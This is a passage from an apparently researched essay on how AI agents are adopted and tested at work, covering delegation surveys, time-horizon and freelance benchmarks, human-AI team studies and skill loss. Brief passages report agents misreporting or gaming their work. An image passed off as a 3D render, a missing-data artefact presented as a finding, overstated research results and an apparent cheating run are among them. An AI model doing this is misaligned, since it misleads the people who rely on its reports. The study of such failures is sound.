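All three groups could use much the same models, so capability alone can't explain the differences between them. Johnston and colleagues point to factors outside the model, such as access to the right files, managers' expectations and whether anyone has set up a way to review the results. This fits Jordan's argument that an intelligent machine is not enough to make a useful system. It also suggests that better models only partly explain why agents took off, since organizations differed greatly in how quickly they put the same models to use.

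OpenAI was an unusually favorable place to start using Codex because its staff had no limits on how much AI they could use, and the company ran training sessions and collected feedback. In January 2026, its legal and recruiting departments hardly used Codex. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of their output, and within another month about 75%. The company was promoting Codex to all its staff at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from employees finding it useful and how much from their employer wanting them to use it.

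Codex was spreading beyond programmers elsewhere too. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% were knowledge workers other than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. They mainly produced work such as reports and spreadsheets, which have no equivalent of a failing test. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI's study has no data on whether the move to agents improved the quality of the work or reduced the total time it took.

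### What people who delegate expect

In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying its users to learn how they feel about handing over work, which session records can't show. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to up to 20 sampled sessions each. People with a larger share of sessions classed as automation were more optimistic about AI's effect on their own work over the next year. This held for pay, job security, finding a new job, meaning, autonomy and contact with other people.

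Brynjolfsson's argument might suggest the reverse, since people who hand their work to a machine should fear losing their bargaining power. The result may arise because enthusiasts delegate more, although it hardly changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude. The people who delegate may also not be the ones who stand to lose. Managers made up 23% of respondents. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing theirs.

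Heavy delegators reported learning as much with AI as other users did. But Anthropic points out that people can lose skills without noticing, so these reports don't rule out the critics' concern about workers who stop practicing.

The sample is far from typical of the workforce. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment. Only 12% were women, and Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period. Even among these committed users, the most common hope for the next ten years was some form of augmentation, such as working with AI on something meaningful. More than half expressed this hope, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Some people must have wanted both, which suggests that users don't see automation and augmentation as rival programs, as the critics often did.

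### Code and research inside Anthropic

The highest figures for delegation come from the laboratories themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported, from internal evidence, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) explained that this figure measures code, not people, after a post that circulated online misreported it as the share of the company's engineers who had "moved to agents".

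The share of code written by AI doesn't measure productivity either. Suppose a developer still writes 100 lines a day, and an agent now adds 400. The agent writes 80% of the code, and there are five times as many lines as before. But if the extra 400 lines are mostly small conveniences, worth as much as 50 of the old lines, the developer's useful output has risen by half. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, makes this argument about a hypothetical 90% share. Its author guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive at that share, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very little value.

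Writing code is also only part of research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", using ratings by its own models. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the figure for August was 26%, with people still supervising. In February it had been under 1%. In the Claude Code study, whose sessions ended in April, people planned and Claude executed. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right, that division of labor may not last.

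Another internal test examined whether Claude could choose a better next step than Anthropic's researchers had at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step is planning, which people mostly did in ordinary Claude Code sessions. Because the test covered only difficult points, it doesn't show that Claude could have run the projects.

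According to notes on an earlier staff survey, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, most Anthropic employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. An employee can use Claude for nearly everything and still have to check or finish most of what it produces.

Checking agents' work became harder as they produced more of it, and human attention came to limit how much they could usefully do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for staff in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken half the working week. Employees instead spent time on what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to make agents' activity visible and monitoring several agents at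 once.

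## What tests of unsupervised work show

When employees can't read everything their agents write, the quality of the unread part matters a lot. If the difficulty claim is right, agents will fail at whole jobs and break down when conditions change. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by giving agents realistic work to do without supervision.

### Why long jobs looked out of reach

In 2023 and 2024, people had a simple arithmetic reason to doubt that agents could do long jobs alone. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes would finish a 100-step job only about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts.

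An agent that can repair its mistakes can take on longer jobs without getting any better at the individual steps. If it catches and fixes nine of every ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. Its chance of finishing 1,000 steps is then 37%, the same as its chance of finishing 100 without repairs.

An agent can only fix the mistakes it notices, though. A coding agent can see from a failed test that something is wrong, but it gets no such signal when its report stresses the wrong finding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the same checks also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, which developers find harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Automatic checks also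 make testing cheap, so the best-known scores tend to come from the kind of work that agents do best.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human times, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

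In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for their November 2026 update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 17 times GPT-5's.

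The trend is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be 17 or 92 hours. Before METR added longer tasks, the best models it tested could solve nearly all of its problems. Understanding AI pointed out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

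Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A 50% chance of success is also a low standard for work that nobody checks. If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. METR's results don't quite fit that assumption. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures must therefore come from a missing ability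 rather than bad luck. A manager can learn which tasks not to give such an agent, but rerunning it won't help with the tasks it always fails.

METR warns against reading its time horizons as forecasts about jobs. Its tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, so they resemble work a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the company. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

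### Work that a client or employer would accept

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. The agent receives the client's brief and files and attempts the whole project. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

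*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, and the best agent at the time succeeded on 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives 16.1%. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

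Better models account for only part of the increase, because the testers also improved the setup. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. Because agents tend to overrate their own work, a second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would. The higher rate is still real, since anyone hiring an agent could use the same setup.

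A success rate of 15.8% can also make Fable 5's work more expensive than a professional's. The professionals' projects cost $600 on average, while the testers capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable result would cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158). Most attempts cost less than the cap, but this estimate leaves out the time the client would spend finding the acceptable results among the failures.

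Checking an agent's work is hard to automate. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A reviewer would have to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to open and inspect the files, and tuned it so that its overall pass rate for older AI models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. It still ranked the AI models well, so it could track progress, but a company that relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work.

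The agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a human would need for the project increased. Agents failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. So compounding errors explain agents' failures less well in freelance work in general than in software. Often the agent lacks a skill that the project needs.

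In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those results if a person had submitted it.

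In one task, a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who had set the limit too low would probably have been embarrassed by the blank answers and looked for a cause.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so the index is a poor guide to choosing between them for this kind of work.

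The count of zero is partly a result of how Epoch chooses tasks. It had already dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the test will always make them look unready. The rise from 65% for Fable 5.1 to 82% for Fable 5.2 is better evidence of how fast the models are improving.

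### Research with and without a proof checker

Agents do worst where part of the job is deciding what would count as a good result. For its update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can apparently meet the bar without being one that METR would use.

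In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI and compared their results with a good method that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 had achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method, so their results did not show whether they could invent it.

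Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The sample is very small, but the outcome matches Epoch's in that the agents could run experiments well enough but had trouble judging their value.

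The same generation of models has done far better in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Many mathematicians considered the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, the most important open problem in their field. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

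Nobody could have trusted a proof of that length without a checker. Even with one mistake per million lines, the chance that 17 million lines contain no mistakes is about 1 in 24 million. With Lean as the checker, Claude could make any number of mistakes along the way, because Lean would reject them until Claude had a version that worked.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes an account in which Alpöge, a specialist, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This looks like the division of labor in ordinary Claude Code sessions, where people plan and the agent executes, except that here the execution included reasoning beyond what any mathematician had managed since 1859.

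In other results, people checked, improved or directed the AI's work. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settled this decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, and the company's researchers then confirmed it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens an internal Anthropic model's proof that two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems are false. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which had filled about 15,000 pages.

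Mathematicians had posed these problems long before, so no model had to find a question worth asking. People also didn't have to argue about whether the answers were good, since a proof is either valid or not. The research tasks that agents failed lacked both advantages. This helps explain how a model could help prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that Epoch found no model ready to take over its staff's work.

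### What "without human help" can mean

Independent testers generally fix the instructions in advance and leave the agent alone. Companies' own demonstrations are harder to interpret. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noticed that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. A prompt that long can contain much of the design, in which case people did much of the planning before the run began.

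Google wrote that the final run needed no guidance or corrections from a person, but it didn't define what would have counted as either. Its software could stop and restart agents that got stuck. After an earlier run in which agents appeared to cheat, the team added safeguards and started again. Google did not report how many trial runs there were, or whether anyone approved, repaired or restarted anything by hand during the final one. The number of attempts matters because if a company publishes the one success from 20 tries, the task is possible, but a customer who tries it once has only about a 5% chance of success.

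Small operating systems are also a common student project, with many examples online. Google acknowledged that the agents might have reproduced one of them but reported no check for copying. It did not release the prompt, code or logs. Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless consider the demonstration part of the growing evidence that agents can make progress for very long periods without getting stuck. They would like independent researchers to run such tests, since ordinary benchmarks can't cover projects of this size.

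Outsiders still depend on what companies let them publish. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help competitors. METR (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of an earlier test of Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. Because of these restrictions, other researchers can't check the conclusions, which may still be correct.

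### Tasks, jobs and messy situations

Agents can now finish many long tasks alone if the instructions are complete and success is easy to check. This counts against the broader version of the difficulty claim, which treated anything built for autonomy as brittle. But agents are still far less reliable than most people would want for unsupervised work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer, at about 40 minutes per task.

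The failures have also changed. AutoGPT got stuck in ways anyone watching could see. The agents of 2026 more often deliver finished work that is wrong, such as the bathroom picture or the pilot experiment with an imaginary finding. Such a failure can be worse than an obvious one because the user has to look for it. The critics disagreed about whether human-like AI would cope better with surprises than narrow software does. These tests can't settle that because none of them compared the two.

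AI agents still cannot do most whole jobs, which supports Brynjolfsson's half of the claim and his finding that machine learning could not do every task in any of 950 occupations. Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not refute him. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are too self-contained, because somebody has already found the client, agreed on the brief and gathered the files. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, thinks the newest models are almost as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he adds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

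In ORGWorld, a benchmark from December 2026 that more closely resembles a job, agents work through simulated nine-hour days in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organization's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a workweek about 16% of the time. People also fail on some days, but they usually fix the problems the next day, so an agent's ability to recover matters as much as its daily score.

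Jordan predicted in 2018 that computers would not soon match people at reasoning abstractly about real situations. Models have since solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, such as one about invariant subspaces, so the forecast would be wrong if it were about abstract reasoning alone. It has held up better for reasoning about real situations. In a biology exercise in which teams of people worked with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was.

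Graduate students make mistakes like those, which are much less basic than the ones models made in 2023. OpenAI also reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. For now, people are better at judging what matters in an unfamiliar situation. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish, so it may be hard to tell when that is no longer true.

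## What experiments with people and AI together show

People still judge unfamiliar situations better than agents do, so one might expect a person and an AI working together to do better than either alone. The value claim and the control claim both depend on something like this. Experiments can test it if they measure how well the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together do the same task.

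### Two standards for a human-AI team

In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 55% right on their own. An AI model got 73%, and people who saw its predictions before deciding got 69%. Seeing the predictions improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they would have done better still by accepting every prediction.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a combination that outperforms the person alone, and "synergy" for one that outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve, because showing a weak performer a strong one's answers usually raises the score. Augmentation may be all that matters where the law requires a person to decide. Elsewhere, an employer whose human-AI teams don't achieve synergy would get better results from the person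 or the AI alone, and would save the cost of the other.

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.64 moves an average score to about the 74th percentile, and a loss of 0.23 moves it to about the 41st.

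The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better, but beat both by 0.46 where people were better. Another experiment used the same design as the hotel review experiment, but with pictures of birds. The AI again got 73% right, but people got 81% alone and 90% with its help.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. By a rough calculation, if the person and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds, which is the limit for someone who always chose correctly between them. The bird group got most of the way to that limit, while the review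 group did worse than the AI alone.

The kind of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing. The creative gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Creative work often includes routine parts that an AI can fill in, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned the parts in advance to the person or the AI.

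These results count against a simple version of the control claim, that having a person approve each decision makes a system more reliable. They don't refute Shneiderman's version, in which systems must be designed so that people can step in effectively. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare, serious mistakes, which a person might catch even while slightly lowering the average.

These experiments provide less evidence for or against the claim about augmentation's value, because Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that the person and the AI could each attempt alone. That excluded work that neither could do without the other, where Brynjolfsson expects augmentation to create most of its value.

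### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than ChatGPT and could only classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

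The loss looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap and the studies are almost entirely different, so the difference isn't good evidence that human-AI teams are getting worse. The loss does show that generative AI has not fixed the problem. Agents may have missed or misread some studies, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Dividing a task so that the person and the AI handle different parts seems to help. Experiments with this design showed more augmentation and more synergy than those without it. This fits how people use Claude Code, where they mostly plan and the agent mostly executes. But researchers chose the design rather than assigning it at random, and they may divide the work mainly in tasks that suit it.

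The earlier analysis found no significant benefit from AI explanations, but the new one found that they were associated with larger gains over people working without AI. A language model can give a reason that a person can check, which may be more useful than a chart of how an older model weighed its inputs.

### Customer support and advertising

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer service workers as a company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. Workers with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, but the effect depended on which workers were compared. Less experienced workers became faster and gave better service, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and gave slightly worse service.

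The study is strong evidence of augmentation in a real workplace, and it covers months of work rather than an hour in a laboratory. It can't show synergy, because the AI never answered customers alone. A company deciding whether to do what Klarna did would need to compare the AI working alone with people using it, and to measure complaints and lost customers as well as speed.

Harang Ju and Sinan Aral came closer to testing an agent as a replacement for a colleague. They had more than 2,000 people make advertisements, some with a human partner and some with an AI agent that could send messages and edit the work. People paired with agents produced more per person than people paired with each other, so the agent replaced one worker and made the other more productive. The teams with agents wrote better text but made worse images, and their advertisements did about as well online as those made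 by human pairs.

How much people delegate also depends on what it costs them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites Wang and Lee's study of 1.8 million prompts, in which people who could see the cost of their use relied less on the model to search for a solution and guided it more with detailed prompts. If that holds elsewhere, GitHub's switch to charging by use may make developers delegate more carefully, even though GitHub earns more when they delegate more.

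### Experienced developers and the trouble with control groups

Early experiments on programming tools found large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers had to build a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. But a basic web server is a common exercise, and the training data for Copilot's model probably included many examples.

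*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested more realistic work. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

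The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Economists had forecast that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers had forecast 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code, and relied on unwritten knowledge that the models didn't have. The models were also unreliable, so the developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the models' output. These findings don't rule out large time savings for a newcomer to a small project.

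People may keep overestimating how much time AI saves them even after it stops slowing them down. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that tasks done with AI feel shorter because they take less effort. A developer might sensibly accept a small delay in exchange for easier work. But employers who ask staff how much time AI saves, and researchers who rely on surveys, will get unreliable answers.

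METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The uncertainty ranges ran from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

By then, coding agents had made the experiment hard to run. Many developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks from the study because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept this restriction.

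A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 5%. With all ten, total time would fall from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of 66%. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup for this reason, though the problem seems to involve a minority of developers and tasks.

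Measuring time became harder too, because a developer who works on something else while an agent does a task has no obvious way to record how long the task took. Developers also said that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, and that the quality of the finished work sometimes differed.

The developers' reluctance is strong evidence that they valued AI, but weaker evidence of how much faster it made them, since the first group had liked a tool that slowed them down. Developers in early 2025 also kept using a tool whose output they mostly rejected, which bears on the control claim's prediction that more reliable tools will be more popular.

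METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. Because nobody has to work without AI, this design avoids the problem of people who refuse to, but it also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

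### How delegation can raise output now and lower it later

Even an accurate measure of speed covers only the period of the experiment. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model what happens if people lose skill by handing over work that would have given them practice. Their model has two equations:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

yearly change in skill = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

The terms mean the following:

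- S is the worker's skill, measured as what the worker produces without AI, and S̄ is the most skill the worker could reach.
- u is how intensively the worker uses AI, from 0 (never) to 1 (for everything).
- α is what the AI contributes whoever is using it.
- β is how much the AI's contribution depends on the worker's skill. A template for routine reports has a low β, and research for a client's strategy has a high one.
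- γ makes each further bit of delegation less useful, because people hand over the easiest work first.
- κ is how quickly people learn with practice and forget without it.

Whoever sets u also has a discount rate, δ, which measures how much less they value a gain that comes later. Caosun and Aral suggest about 0.10 for a worker planning a ten-year career and 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay three years.

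For a simple case, set S̄, α, β and γ to 1 and κ to 0.3, and start with a fully skilled worker. Output then simplifies to S + u − u², and the best choice of u is [1 − κ/(δ + κ)]/2. For the patient worker, this is (1 − 0.3/0.4)/2, or 0.125. The manager would choose about 0.26. The results are:

| | No AI | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use (u) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| Output at first | 1 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
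| Skill in the long run | 1 | 0.875 | 0.74 |
| Output in the long run | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Years until output falls below 1 | – | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Total output, discounted at the worker's rate | 10 | 10.16 | 9.97 |

The worker uses AI despite knowing that output will eventually fall below its old level, because nearly seven years of higher output outweigh a small permanent loss. A warning about skill loss therefore wouldn't change the worker's choice. The manager pushes AI use higher and will probably have left by the time output falls below its old level. The worker then ends up slightly worse off than if AI had never arrived, which Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap.

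In this model, workers who choose for themselves can't fall into the trap, since they could always choose no AI. They fall into it only when the choice is made by someone who is less patient or who ignores what the skill is worth to them outside the job. A programmer who could work for many other companies has more reason to protect a skill than the current employer does. This gives Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power a mechanism that requires no layoffs, in which workers who keep their jobs gradually lose the expertise that made it possible to leave.

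When β is below 1, AI helps less skilled workers more, as the call-center tool did. The gap between workers narrows at first, but novices then use AI the most and practice the least, while experts keep improving. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, anyone who starts below about a third of their potential eventually loses all skill, while anyone who starts above that level reaches full potential.

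*The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole organizations, where the loss of skills doesn't show up in the accounts. Output rises at first whether or not staff are losing skills, so a company would have to test people without AI to find out.

The model's conclusions depend on its assumption that AI use always reduces skill on balance. It leaves out AI that teaches, as well as new skills that people gain, such as when a programmer forgets some syntax but gets better at designing systems. The numbers in the table also depend on values chosen for illustration. If α were 1.5 instead of 1, the worker's long-run output would rise above 1, though skill would fall further.

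### What researchers have measured about skill

Shen and Tamkin ran a randomized experiment on programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI scored about 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those who could not. According to Caosun and Aral, participants who delegated the coding learned the least, and those who stayed mentally engaged did better but not as well as the group without AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of studies of this kind, reporting that some ways of working with AI preserved learning among programmers and students.

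Barcaui similarly found that students who had used ChatGPT to learn remembered significantly less 45 days later than those who had not. These experiments show people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one. Ehsan and colleagues found a better example of loss in a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI to support their decisions. The specialists became more productive at first, but their own judgment gradually dulled, which the researchers called "intuition rust".

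In the call-center study, by contrast, workers who had been using the software still did better during outages than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. Those workers read each suggestion and decided whether to send it. A person who gives an agent a whole task may never see the steps they could have learned from.

Evidence from older tools doesn't settle the question either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' skills instead of eroding them. But pupils with a calculator still have to work out which calculation to do, and a language model can do that for them too.

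People's own reports about working with AI, including reports from people who delegate heavily to Claude, are unreliable. In research by Shaw and Nave, people adopted AI suggestions with little scrutiny and became more confident even after the AI had made mistakes.

Keeping a person involved is not enough to protect skill. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) catalogued ways in which AI agents could go wrong at work and found that 97% of the scenarios involving lost ability came from augmentation. Most of these described people who stopped questioning or checking what the agent produced. A catalog of scenarios can't show how often this happens, and augmentation may dominate partly because people whose jobs an agent has taken can no longer lose skills at work. Still, the finding points to a weakness in the critics' case, which mostly treated assistance as the safe option.

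Caosun and Aral suggest a better experiment, in which a company randomly assigns different levels of AI use and tests its workers without AI every six months. Judging by METR's experience, recruiting volunteers would be difficult. AI outages might help, since they force heavy users to work unaided, as they did at the call center.

### Whether a stronger model still needs a partner

As models improve, a person who checks each answer has fewer mistakes to catch and just as many chances to introduce new ones. A reviewer who corrects 60% of an AI's mistakes and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers would raise accuracy from 73% to about 86%, but would lower it from 95% to about 93%. Review stops being worthwhile when the AI is right about 92% of the time, unless the reviewer also gets better or the remaining mistakes are especially harmful.

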